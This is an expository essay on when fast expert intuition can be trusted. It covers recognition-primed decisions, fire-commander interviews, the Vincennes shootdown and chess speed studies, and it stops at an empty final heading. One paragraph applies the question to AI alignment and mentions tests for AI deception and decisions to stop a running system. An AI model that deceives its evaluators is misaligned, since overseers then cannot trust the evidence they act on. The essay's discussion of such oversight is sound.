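# When Fast Expert Intuition Can Be Trusted: Recognition-Primed Decisions and the Validity of Environments

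## Two research traditions on expert intuition

Expert intuition is the fast judgment of people with long experience in a field, made without conscious step-by-step reasoning. It can be excellent, as when a fire commander senses that a burning house is about to collapse, or a nurse on a neonatal ward senses that an infant is ill before the blood test comes back positive. It can also be nearly worthless, as when a stock trader feels that a share is about to rise, or a political analyst feels certain how a country will look in ten years. All four people feel sure. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that this confidence is little help in judging whether an intuition is correct, because people do not know where their intuitions come from, and correct intuitions feel no different from mistaken ones.

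An *intuition* is a judgment that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the cues that produced it. A *cue* is an observable feature of a situation that a judge may use, such as smoke color or a patient's skin tone, and a person can use one for years without being able to name it. When Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked neonatal nurses how they spotted infections so early, the nurses at first could not say. The researchers then went back through particular cases with them and identified a range of cues. Some were still missing from the nursing and medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A *heuristic* is a mental shortcut, typically answering an easy question in place of a hard one. *Expert* is harder to define. For now it can mean someone whom colleagues recognize as performing at the top of the profession, though many researchers would not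 accept that as proof of skill.

Two groups of researchers have studied expert intuition, mostly separately. Klein helped found naturalistic decision-making (NDM), the study of how experienced people decide in real settings under time pressure and uncertainty. Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded heuristics and biases, the study of mental shortcuts and the predictable errors they cause.

### Naturalistic decision-making

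NDM grew out of research on chess. In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study of how strong players choose a move. He found that the main difference between grandmasters and mediocre players arose before they began calculating ahead. Grandmasters saw the promising moves almost at once, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. He remarked that the world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

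*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) examined what happens in those five seconds. Three players, ranging from a master to a novice, did two tasks. In one, they rebuilt a chess position on a second board while the original stayed in view. In the other, they saw the position for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory. Chase and Simon used each new glance at the original, or each long pause in the memory task, to mark the boundary between groups of pieces that the player took in as units. The sample was tiny, but the method gave them a way to study what a player perceives. From this line of work, they estimated that a master can immediately recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. The pattern count is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, and other chess researchers have disputed it.

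Herbert Simon later turned the result into a general definition. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. On this account, a nurse recognizes a gravely ill infant in much the same way as she notices that a friend looks tired, or as a small child sees that an animal is a dog. The definition implies a limit, since an expert can only recall what experience has put into memory.

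In the mid-1980s Klein and two colleagues took the idea out of the laboratory by studying fire crew commanders, and found that they usually made good decisions without comparing options. Several other researchers were by then also studying decisions at work. They shared the complaint that existing research had focused on what Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly call the "decision event" in the first chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993): one person surveys a fixed set of alternatives, weighs the likely consequences of each against stable goals, and picks one. Real decisions seldom happen that way. One of their examples is a banker who wakes with blinding pain in his face. An emergency physician suspects stress, a dentist replaces two fillings, and a specialist then performs a root canal. The attacks keep getting worse until a neurologist recognizes, within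 five minutes, a classic case of trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder. The hard part was recognizing what kind of case it was, rather than choosing from a list, and the neurologist's training had prepared him to recognize it.

The US Navy entered the field after one of its crews made the same mistake about what kind of case it faced, with far worse consequences. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in a gunfight with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which its crew had mistaken for an F-14 fighter. The missiles killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes. Just over seven minutes passed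 between the first radar contact and the missile's impact, and the captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

Early in that period, an operator reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner never sent it. The operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the plane took off, and the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. But the "F-14" label spread through the control room, and later reports were consistent with it. Crew members called out that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, though the tapes show it climbing steadily. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to show that he had heard. The commanding officer of a nearby ship, USS *Sides*, later recalled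 judging the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because of precedent and partly because his crew had detected no radar signals from it.

Navy medical experts told the investigators that the officer relaying the altitude had unconsciously distorted the data to fit a story he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The report also allows that he may have simply misread his screen and confused altitude with range. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the altitude reports had settled the captain's decision, given how many other signs were misleading. The episode is therefore poor evidence for any one theory of error, but it did show that a group of experienced people with excellent instruments could confidently misidentify a situation.

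The investigators recommended research on how stress affects crews in such control rooms, and the Navy set up a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Three of its researchers described the plan in a paper printed in Collyer's *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (1992). They planned to measure how decisions deteriorate under pressure, then develop training and displays to counter the effect. One way to add pressure was to make a possibly hostile aircraft appear closer to the ship, which gave the team less time. They meant to build partly on Klein's theory of how fire commanders decide.

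Accounts differ on how much the disaster had to do with the founding of NDM. Kahneman and Klein write that it crystallized the movement and led to the meeting at which the field took shape. The preface to *Decision Making in Action*, written much closer to the time, doesn't mention the *Vincennes* and traces the meeting to a research program that the Army Research Institute began in 1985, three years before the shooting. The dates better fit the account by Klein and Wright (2016) in *Macrocognition*, which also names Orasanu's Army program as the catalyst and cites the *Vincennes* to explain why the Navy was so interested.

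The meeting took place in Dayton, Ohio, on 25–27 September 1989. More than 30 people attended, from fields ranging from weather forecasting and medicine to nuclear power-plant control, and they coined the name "naturalistic decision making" (NDM). Researchers had developed nine separate models of real-world decisions in parallel. According to Klein (2008), they had all reached similar conclusions: experienced people use what they know to classify a situation quickly, and the classification suggests what to do. Some laboratory psychologists were unimpressed. When four NDM researchers reviewed their field in a journal in 2001, the editors printed 16 commentaries, whose main theme was that NDM needed more rigorous and controlled methods. The NDM researchers replied, in effect, that they could not study experience by giving students unfamiliar tasks in controlled experiments. Both complaints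 have some force. Interviews about past incidents can show how experts think, but they are a weak way to measure how often experts are right.

### Heuristics and biases

The other tradition began with the question of how often experts are right. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. The outcomes included academic success and whether patients would turn violent. Meehl attributed the judges' poorer results partly to systematic errors, such as ignoring how common an outcome is in general when discussing a particular patient. He later published an essay explaining that he had stopped going to clinical case conferences because his colleagues' uncritical trust in their own intuition annoyed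 him too much.

Kahneman came across Meehl's book a year after it was published, when he was a soldier doing psychological research for the Israeli army. One of his duties was to assess candidates for officer training from field tests and a personal interview. He came away feeling strongly that he knew each candidate, and convinced that he could predict how the person would do in training and eventually in combat. Results from the officer school later showed that his assessments had predicted almost nothing. He was struck that, even knowing this, he felt just as certain about the next candidate. He named this the *illusion of validity*.

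In their first study together, in 1969, Kahneman and Tversky asked statisticians and research methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases a psychological experiment would need. The experts answered intuitively, chose badly, and failed to apply rules they certainly knew. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that faulty statistical intuitions survive both formal training and actual experience, and advised researchers to calculate the number of cases instead.

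Much of the later work was about where wrong intuitions come from. One puzzle is to guess the grade average of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at the age of four. Most people immediately think of a number about as impressive as her early reading. They have judged how precocious Julie was and reported the result as a grade. But early reading is only weakly related to grades at graduation, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average student's. Researchers in this tradition never claimed that all intuition is faulty, though critics sometimes think they did. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 that heuristics are generally quite useful but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors.

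### Two standards of expertise

The two camps also judge expertise by different standards, which explains much of their disagreement. NDM researchers mostly rely on the judgment of peers. A fire captain counts as an expert, for example, if other firefighters say that a blaze would have spread less under that captain than under another. This method requires agreement among colleagues and some sign, even if unquantified, that their agreement tracks real success. Researchers in the tradition of Meehl compare the professional with the best statistical model that can be built from the same information. By this standard, a professional falls short if a formula combining a few variables predicts new cases more accurately.

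The second standard is much harder to meet, and a person can meet the first without meeting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trainees correctly predict the outcome for 60 patients in 100, an experienced clinician for 70, and a formula for 75. Researchers from both traditions would agree on these facts, but an NDM researcher would see a skilled practitioner whose methods are worth learning and passing on, while a heuristics-and-biases researcher would see someone who should let the formula decide.

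Each standard is usable only in some settings. Comparing a fire captain with the best formula requires a large set of similar fires and a reliable measure of how well each one went, and most of the work that NDM researchers study has neither. Peer judgment is unreliable where colleagues rarely find out who was right, because a profession can then agree on its best members on the basis of confidence or fluency. The two traditions therefore tended to study different people. NDM researchers sought out practitioners whose successes their colleagues had seen, while researchers in the other tradition studied people in fields where someone had recorded the outcomes.

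### The joint paper of 2009

Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed. Stuart Armstrong, who surveyed research on expertise for the online forum LessWrong, sorted it into four "silos" that largely ignore one another, and gave their collaboration as one of the exceptions. They expected strong disagreement but subtitled their paper "A Failure to Disagree". They wrote that their sharpest remaining differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts caught out, while Klein enjoyed stories in which formal procedures fail. They agreed that a professional's skilled intuition can develop only where the environment offers cues stably related to what the person is judging, and where the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid and clear feedback.

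People who work on artificial intelligence now have to make judgments of this kind too. *AI alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and *alignment evidence* is any observation that bears on whether a system does so, such as its answers in a test for deception or a log of its actions on a real task. Someone deciding whether to release a system, or to stop one already running, may have to act on such evidence before anyone has had time to analyze it properly. The decision may then rest on an experienced researcher's first impression of the evidence.

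## How fire commanders decide without comparing options

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) report that the fire commanders they interviewed had seldom compared even two courses of action. When Gary Klein went to the fire service in 1985, he and his two colleagues expected that a commander with only seconds to act would compare two options because there was no time to consider them all. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but it proved too conservative.

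The US Army Research Institute funded the research. Fire commanders were suitable subjects because they have long experience and very little time to decide, and lives depend on their decisions.

### The 1985 interviews

Seven of the ten fire departments the researchers approached agreed to take part. The team tried riding along on calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby, so they relied on interviews. The 26 officers they interviewed had served for an average of 23 years, and all had served for at least 12. Sixteen were chiefs. Each officer described at least one incident that was unusual or hard to command, which gave 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. A few of these overlap. For example, a week-long fire at an oil pumping station counts as three incidents, and two officers of different rank described the same fire. Nineteen incidents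 were less than a year old, and four were more than five years old.

Interviews generally lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. The interviewers then went back over it to build a timeline and asked about each decision: what the officer knew then, which other options came to mind, and how the officer settled on one. Because the interviewers worried that officers would say what they seemed to want to hear, they asked first about rules, calculation and the weighing of options, and explored other explanations only when these did not account for the decision.

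The officers didn't think they were making decisions. In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, a workshop talk, Klein (1995) recalled that each of them told the team so at the start. One described a fairly ordinary house fire in which he had parked the truck, got out the hoses and gone inside. When Klein asked why he hadn't fought the fire from outside, the officer said he obviously had to go in, because water from outside would have driven the fire deeper into the house. He had taken account of the fire, the structure and the distance to other buildings, and had never felt that there was another option.

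The researchers therefore counted a *decision point* wherever an officer could have done something else, whether or not the officer had thought of it. Sometimes they had to suggest the alternative themselves, including things only a novice would try. They found 156 decision points, about five per incident, and sorted them by how the officer had arrived at an action.

| How the officer arrived at an action | Decision points | Under a minute |
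|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to past experience | 127 | 114 |
| Deliberated between options | 18 | 5 |
| Constructed a new option | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 156 | 122 |

Officers handled 81 percent of the decision points by matching, and spent less than a minute on 78 percent of all decision points. Eight of the 18 deliberations came from the oil pumping station fire, where local crews had never faced anything similar and mostly decided in groups. Without that fire, the share handled by matching rises to 87 percent.

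Even when officers compared options, they did so briefly. One needed to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could send the firefighter up the remaining side rails or bring in a hand ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer. Another, dealing with the gas leak, wondered whether to break into an empty house or look for someone with a key. He decided against breaking in because he knew that the public thinks of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". Officers who deliberated typically based their choice on one consideration, such as safety or time, and none of them looked for more options.

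### From recognition to action

Klein and his colleagues called their explanation the *recognition-primed decision* (RPD) model. It begins with a *prototype*, a general pattern built up from many similar cases. Only three of the 127 matches relied on a particular remembered fire, though the researchers had expected officers to reason this way. In one, a commander looked up at a billboard over a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. The commander took a single warning from the earlier fire, not a plan. The researchers suggest that after hundreds of house fires, memories of individual fires merge into a sense of what is typical.

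An officer who arrives at a fire matches it to a prototype using visible cues, the goals that seem achievable, and causal factors such as what is burning and where the fire can spread. The prototype supplies expectations about what will happen next and a list of actions, starting with the most typical. If there is no time to evaluate the first action, the officer can order it immediately. Otherwise, the officer imagines carrying it out in this particular building, and orders it if it seems likely to work. If it nearly works, the officer changes it, and if no change will fix it, the officer moves on to the next action. The word "primed" in "recognition-primed" fits because recognition suggests an action that the officer may still reject.

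Klein (1993), in *A Recognition-Primed Decision (RPD) Model of Rapid Decision Making*, analyzes how a commander responded to a reported fire in the basement of a four-story apartment building. The commander saw no smoke from outside. In the basement he found flames climbing the laundry chute and recognized a vertical fire that had only just started. His goal was to put it out before it spread, and the cue that now mattered was how far up the chute it had gone. He expected his crews could get above it in time, so he sent hoses to the first and second floors.

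The crews reported that they were too late. The commander walked back to the front of the building and saw smoke coming from under the eaves. He pictured the fire reaching the top of the chute and pushing smoke along the fourth-floor hall. It was now a different kind of fire, and his focus shifted almost entirely to evacuating the building, which he had not considered at the start. He called a second alarm and ordered search and rescue. The front stairway, which had hardly mattered until then, became the main escape route.

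In this example, the officer's expectations matter because events that contradict them show that the first reading of the situation may be wrong. In another house fire, a captain ordered his crew out moments before the floor collapsed. He did so because the fire wasn't reacting as it should, although he attributed the decision to a "sixth sense".

This skill is hard to reduce to rules that a beginner could follow. "If the firefighters are in danger, remove them" is an excellent rule, but only for someone who can tell when they are in danger. At a plastics factory, one commander aimed his hoses at what he thought was the base of the fire and waited for the smoke to turn whitish, which should happen within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the base. The smoke stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. His men on the roof then reported that the roof felt spongy. Any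 roof can feel spongy to an inexperienced firefighter, so he climbed up to check, then ordered everyone off.

A rescue after a car crash shows how an officer tests an action by imagining it. The driver was unconscious, the doors had jammed, and the crash had nearly torn off the roof. Other firefighters shouted for the "jaws of life", a hydraulic tool for prying metal apart, which was the standard way to open such a car. The officer in charge instead imagined lifting the driver out through the top, including the angle at which to move him and where a board would support his back. He ran through the plan at least twice, found no problem and ordered it. The rescue succeeded, although he had not imagined that the driver's legs would be wedged under the dashboard, and other firefighters had to free them.

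Kahneman and Klein connect this kind of rehearsal with what de Groot called *progressive deepening* in chess masters, who would take a favorite move and follow it further and further ahead. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes the model as a blend of fast, intuitive matching and slow, conscious, analytical imagining. He argues that matching alone would be too risky, because it sometimes produces flawed options, and that analysis alone would be so slow that the fire would be out of control before the commander had finished.

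### Three variants of the model

Klein later divided the model into three variants, set out in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (1997). In a *simple match*, the commander recognizes the situation and does the usual thing, like the officer who obviously had to go inside. Klein thinks this is probably the most common case.

Commanders use *evaluation* when they understand the situation but need to check the obvious action, as in the car rescue. During a large forest fire, a command team planned to move crews along a certain road. One member pointed out that a slight shift in the wind could bring the fire across it. The others saw the danger, so they closed the road and switched to a less convenient one. They never listed the advantages and disadvantages of the two roads.

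Commanders use *diagnosis* when something doesn't fit or the situation is unclear from the start. They try to build a story that accounts for the evidence. If two stories compete, they may develop both and judge which is more consistent and plausible. In this variant, commanders compare explanations rather than actions.

One of Klein's examples from 1993 fits this variant and shows how badly diagnosis can go wrong. An Israeli general had to decide what to do about a Libyan airliner that had strayed off course. At first he was willing to treat it as a lost commercial flight. Then the pilot appeared to prepare for landing but fled west instead. The general tried to think of a plausible reason for an honest pilot to do that, found none, and concluded that the flight was not legitimate. He decided to force it down. The airliner really was lost, and most of the people on board died. Klein thinks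 it is hard, even in hindsight, to name a better strategy. But failing to imagine an innocent explanation is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially when the person has only minutes to think.

A story that explains a situation can also keep a decision maker from seeing a mistake. In his 1995 talk, Klein described reviewing 25 decisions that his team had labeled poor. Lack of experience was by far the most common reason. In some cases, though, the decision maker had all the necessary information but explained away each clue that didn't fit.

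### The overpass rescue

One winter night a rescue squad went to help a woman who had threatened to jump from a highway overpass. They found her semi-conscious, lying face down across the metal supports of a road sign above an interstate. The lieutenant put his crew's safety first, but two of his men climbed down to her without safety ropes and took hold of her arms and legs just before she began to slide. The lieutenant now had to find a way to secure her.

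He first thought of the standard equipment, a Kingsley harness, which snaps on quickly from the front. He imagined turning her over to fit it and saw that this would endanger both her and his men. He also considered attaching it from behind, but judged that this would severely strain her back, which tests the next day confirmed. Next he thought of a Howd strap, also standard equipment, and rejected it because it too attaches from the front. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, but found none simple enough to explain to his crew. Finally he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear around the waist to clip themselves to a ladder. It has a single buckle and goes on easily from behind. Less than a minute after reaching the overpass, he ordered one brought out.

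The lieutenant considered four options one at a time and never compared one with another. The researchers think he recalled the two standard options from memory in a set order, with the harness first and the strap as the backup. He had to invent the other two.

Once the belt was on her, he told the crew how to rig a Howd strap to her upper body so that they could raise her, but they could not follow his directions. The woman began to slip off the bar. Another crew had raised a ladder beneath her, and he decided to let them take her, using the belt to guide her down. But a ladder belt is made to fit a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman was slender and limp. Even at its tightest the belt was too big, and she slid through it into the arms of the crew on the ladder.

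A ladder in the right place saved the woman. The lieutenant realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope around her wrists. Rescue crews no longer thought of rope as a main tool, and it hadn't occurred to him. Klein and colleagues consider the rope the only workable choice of the five, although nobody tried it. The case is awkward for admirers of expert intuition because the lieutenant's experience let him quickly see what was wrong with the standard equipment but also limited the options he thought of. He also failed to foresee that the belt would not fit.

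### Other ways to choose

Lipshitz (1993), in *Decision Making in Realistic Settings*, distinguishes recognition from ordinary choice by the reason for acting. A person who compares options takes an action because they expect it to have better consequences than the alternatives, whereas a person who matches takes it because it is appropriate to the situation. That can be a complete reason even if they have thought of no alternative.

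The standard method for comparing options is to list them, choose criteria such as speed and safety, and give each criterion a weight *w*. The decision maker then gives every option a rating *r* on every criterion, and adds up each option's score:

*S* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

One way to decide is to rate every option on every criterion and choose the one with the highest score. With four options and five criteria, this takes 20 ratings, all of which must be finished before anyone acts. A commander who uses recognition may need to consider only one option.

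Psychologists had already proposed several shortcuts. In *elimination by aspects*, which Amos Tversky described in 1972, a person starts with several options, drops all those that fail the first criterion, and applies further criteria until one option is left. If the lieutenant had used this method, starting with the criterion "attaches easily from behind", he would have dropped the harness and the strap at once and chosen the ladder belt without asking whether it was the right size. Klein and colleagues object to the method because the last option left may still be unacceptable. Their objection is sound, but the lieutenant chose the same belt and overlooked the same flaw by the method they describe. They also point out that a person using elimination by aspects can't add a new option without starting again. Recognition has a real advantage here, since the lieutenant thought of the belt only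 after rejecting everything else.

Deciding by *conjunctive standards* is closer to the RPD model. A person takes one option at a time, checks it against a minimum standard on each criterion, and rejects it if it fails any of them. The officers also considered options one at a time, but they judged each one by picturing it being carried out and noticing where it went wrong, rather than by working through a list of standards.

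Fire commanders' decisions best fit *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Fires grow exponentially, so a decent action now is usually worth more than an excellent one in five minutes. According to Klein and colleagues, Simon did not explain how people can rely on finding a workable option without generating a large number. If options came to mind in random order, a satisficer might have to reject many bad ones before finding it. In the RPD model, experience brings good options to mind first. The page *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Klein's website presents this as the model's most critical assertion. Klein and others later tested this claim with chess players.

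None of these methods would have led the lieutenant to the rope. Side-by-side comparison finds the best option on a list, and the rope was not on his. Formal analysis might have helped if it had included a deliberate search for more options, but he had no time to search.

Klein thinks recognition suits experienced people who have little time, changing conditions and vague goals. Comparing options makes more sense when people must justify a choice, settle a conflict between groups, handle complex calculations or find the best option. He gives the example of the Denver police, who used a formal comparison to choose a type of bullet. There was no hurry, and the choice had to satisfy both officers and citizens. In battle planning, he considers recognition good enough for drawing up one's own plan but dangerous for predicting the enemy's, because a planner who stops at the first plausible answer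 may miss the worst thing the enemy could do.

### How far to trust the interviews

The figure of 81 percent depends heavily on what counts as a decision. The researchers first defined decision making as choosing one option from a set of two or more, and by that definition most of their 156 cases were not decisions. Klein later redefined a decision as committing to an action when plausible alternatives exist, even if the person doesn't identify them. This is reasonable, since an officer who goes inside has committed a crew to that action whether or not he thought of another. But it leaves the researchers to judge what was plausible, and the more of the obvious choices they count as decisions, the higher the share of matching will be. Klein wrote in 1993 that the first study had included trivial decisions, although the original report describes them as non-trivial.

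When Klein's team studied fire commanders a second time and counted only non-routine decisions, the share made without comparing options fell to 58 percent for experts and 46 percent for novices. Klein's 1993 chapter also gives 51 percent for teams fighting forest fires, 42 percent for tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training, and 60 percent for experienced design engineers, who were not under time pressure. These figures may be somewhat low, because the coders classed a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly. In 2008 Klein summarized the share as generally 80 to 90 percent, which fits the first fire study but not these later ones. Together, the studies suggest that experienced people often act without comparing options, but do compare them in a large minority of hard decisions.

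A more basic problem is that the evidence consists of officers' memories of their own thoughts. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are often unaware of what influences their responses. Klein and colleagues reply that they asked officers to recreate what they were seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment, instead of simply asking why they had acted. When the interviewers suggested options that the officers might have considered, the officers firmly insisted that they hadn't considered them, which makes it less likely that they were just being agreeable. Klein and colleagues still allow that the memories may be inaccurate, and they offer the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model.

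The officers may have compared options unconsciously. In his 1993 chapter, Klein accepts that he can't rule this out, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it happened. He adds that it seems unlikely that people could apply an analytical strategy in under a minute, and that the officers described a different strategy that made more sense. This answers someone who simply assumes a hidden comparison, but it doesn't show that there was none, because officers can only deny what they would have noticed. The neonatal nurses could not at first name the cues they were using, so experts' reports of what did not happen in their own minds deserve some caution.

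The coding is another weak point. Each incident took three to seven hours to code, and the team decided that it was impractical to check formally whether two people would code an incident the same way. Instead, a second interviewer criticized each analysis and the two principal investigators reread it. All of these people knew the project and its ideas. In 1987, other members of Klein's group measured agreement between coders at 87 to 94 percent. This is good evidence that people can apply the categories consistently, but it doesn't show that the team did so in 1985.

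The team also deliberately chose unusual incidents, which might make the results unrepresentative. They reply that even an unusual fire involves many routine decisions, and that hard cases should, if anything, exaggerate how often officers deliberate. This is convincing about deliberation but less helpful for judging how well recognition works, since the incidents officers remember and choose to describe may not have had typical outcomes. Officers selected only five of the 32 incidents because the outcome had been disappointing.

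The researchers say they were interested in how officers decide, not in whether the decisions were correct, but they did find errors of judgment. At a fire in an old mansion, a chief and his superior went up to the second floor to supervise. The crew pulled down the ceiling and saw no fire in the attic, and the two men were 95 percent sure that it was out. Then flames came up the only stairway, because the fire had spread down through a space inside a wall. Everyone escaped through the windows, but the building could not be saved. The chief had moved from one reading of the fire to the next without weighing alternatives, just as commanders whose readings were right had done.

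## How accurate experts' fast judgments are when tested

Klein's team could describe how fire commanders decide but had no way to score the decisions. Today's chess programs are much stronger than any human player, so researchers can use them to compare the move a grandmaster chose in seconds with the best move on the board. For this reason, most of the careful measurements of fast expert judgment come from chess, with a few from sport and medicine.

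A "good" fast judgment by an expert can mean one that is better than a novice's, good enough to act on, or as good as the expert would make after more thought. A grandmaster with five minutes for a whole game will easily beat most amateurs, but will play worse than with two hours. People often talk past each other about intuition because one side points out that experts' quick judgments are better than novices', while the other points out that experts improve when they think for longer.

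Chess also has a reliable measure of who is an expert. Chess federations calculate a player's *Elo rating* from results against other rated players. Beginners have ratings below 1000 and grandmasters above 2500. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 points gives 91 percent.

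### Judging a position in five seconds

In *Intuition in chess* (2023), Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues showed 63 players a series of positions for five seconds each. The weakest players were candidate masters, with ratings of 2000 to 2200, and 17 were world-class. Eight had ratings above 2700, at a time when only 39 people in the world did. The players judged which side was ahead and by how much, on a seven-step scale, rather than choosing a move. The researchers then compared their answers with a chess program's. A player can sometimes find a good move by looking at one corner of the board, but has to take in the whole position to judge who is winning.

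Stronger players were more accurate, and skill accounted for 44 percent of the variation in error, which is a lot for a group with no beginners. The stronger players took no longer to answer. Everyone did worse on positions with more pieces. This result fits Herbert Simon's view that experts build their understanding from small familiar patterns. It counts against the view of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart that experts grasp a situation as a whole without picking out its parts.

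So experts see more than weaker players in a few seconds. But the players in this experiment never got a longer look, so it can't show how much a longer look would have helped them.

### Whether the best idea comes first

Klein's model depends on experience bringing good options to mind first. Researchers can test this by asking people to list options in the order they think of them, then rating each one. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) did this with chess players in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* and concluded that skilled players tend to think of their strongest option first.

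Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, proposed a similar rule for handball players, who have to think up their own options during a game. Under this rule, a player searches for options in order of how well they fit the situation, stops after a few and picks the first. The players typically stopped after three or four options and chose the first more than 60 percent of the time. That figure measures how often players trusted their first idea, but not whether the idea was good. Raab and Laborde (2011), in *When to blink and when to think*, measured the quality of choices in an experiment with 54 handball players. They found that players who preferred to decide intuitively made faster and better choices than players who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also the more intuitive players, so their skill may explain both the preference and the better choices.

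Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested 34 chess players: ten masters with an average rating of about 2500, 14 experts at about 2230 and ten "advanced" players at about 1660. Each player saw four positions and had 15 seconds to write down a move, then 45 seconds to list other candidates, and then four more minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, rated the moves from 1 (a blunder that loses) to 5 (the best move), with 2 for an inaccurate move that might cause trouble and 3 for a move that held the balance.

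The masters' first candidate was significantly better than their second and third. The researchers found no such difference among the experts or the advanced players, although many of these players listed too few moves for a good test. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave the same four positions to 92 weaker players. The first move again had no significant advantage over later ones, and players kept it as their final choice only 37 percent of the time. A person seems to need to be very good before their first idea is reliably their best. Experience alone is probably not enough, since an expert rated 2230 is already far stronger than almost everyone who plays chess.

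### What extra time adds

In blitz chess, each player has about five minutes for the whole game, which leaves little time to calculate ahead. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, reasoned that if chess skill is mostly fast recognition, the best players at slow chess should also be the best at blitz. This held in the blitz tournaments he analyzed, where players' blitz ranking accounted for 64 to 81 percent of the variation in their ranking by ordinary rating (a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9). Burns concluded that differences in skill come largely from fast processes.

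His result is compatible with people playing much worse in blitz, because a correlation like this compares players with one another. If every player lost the same amount of strength at high speed, their order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. The players who recognize patterns best may also calculate best, in which case blitz results would predict results in slow games even if calculation mattered a great deal.

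A better test compares the same players at different speeds. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) examined how well Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against about half a dozen grandmaster-level opponents at once. He had much less time per move than in a normal game, and they judged that he played only slightly worse. His rating in these games was 2646, against his usual 2750. By the formula above, a player rated 2750 can expect to score about 65 percent against one rated 2646. The drop would have taken Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth, so he was clearly weaker when hurried but still a strong grandmaster.

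Roberta Calderwood, who had worked on the fire study, compared three chess masters with three much weaker players in blitz and in slower games. A chess expert rated the moves, and only the weaker players' moves seemed to get worse in blitz. But Vidulich and Tsang (2026) point out in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* that the same ratings failed to separate the two groups in the slower games, although the masters should have won nearly all of them. Ratings that missed this difference in skill could easily have missed a decline in the masters' play.

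Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to score grandmasters' moves and reported in 2003 that the players made more and larger blunders in rapid games than in standard ones. Vidulich and Tsang then compared standard chess with the much faster blitz. They matched 104 pairs of games from a tournament in Wijk aan Zee, in the Netherlands, where 20 grandmasters had played both kinds of game in 1998 or 1999. The matching ensured that each player faced the same opponents at both speeds. A program calculated how much worse each move was than the best one available, in units roughly equal to the value of a pawn. They left out the standard opening moves, which players know by heart.

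| | Standard games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Moves for which the program found a better one | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of these errors, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Eighteen of the 20 grandmasters did worse in blitz, and the average loss per move nearly doubled. The measure seems meaningful, because at both speeds losers gave away about twice as much per move as winners, or more. The program that scored the moves is old by today's standards, but its mistakes could produce this result only if they favored slow games.

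The same table shows that when grandmasters averaged 7.5 seconds per move, the program still could not improve on 73 percent of their moves.

Players also choose how long to think, which can make speed look better than it is. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, a 2022 analysis of more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 professional games, found that faster moves were better on average.

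Professionals move quickly when they know what to do and slow down when the position is hard, so the link between longer thinking and worse moves does not mean that thinking makes moves worse. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* also reports that, among moves that took equally long, those made under greater time pressure were worse. An expert's quick answer may therefore be a good sign if the expert was free to take longer, but much less so if time pressure forced it.

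### First thoughts and considered ones

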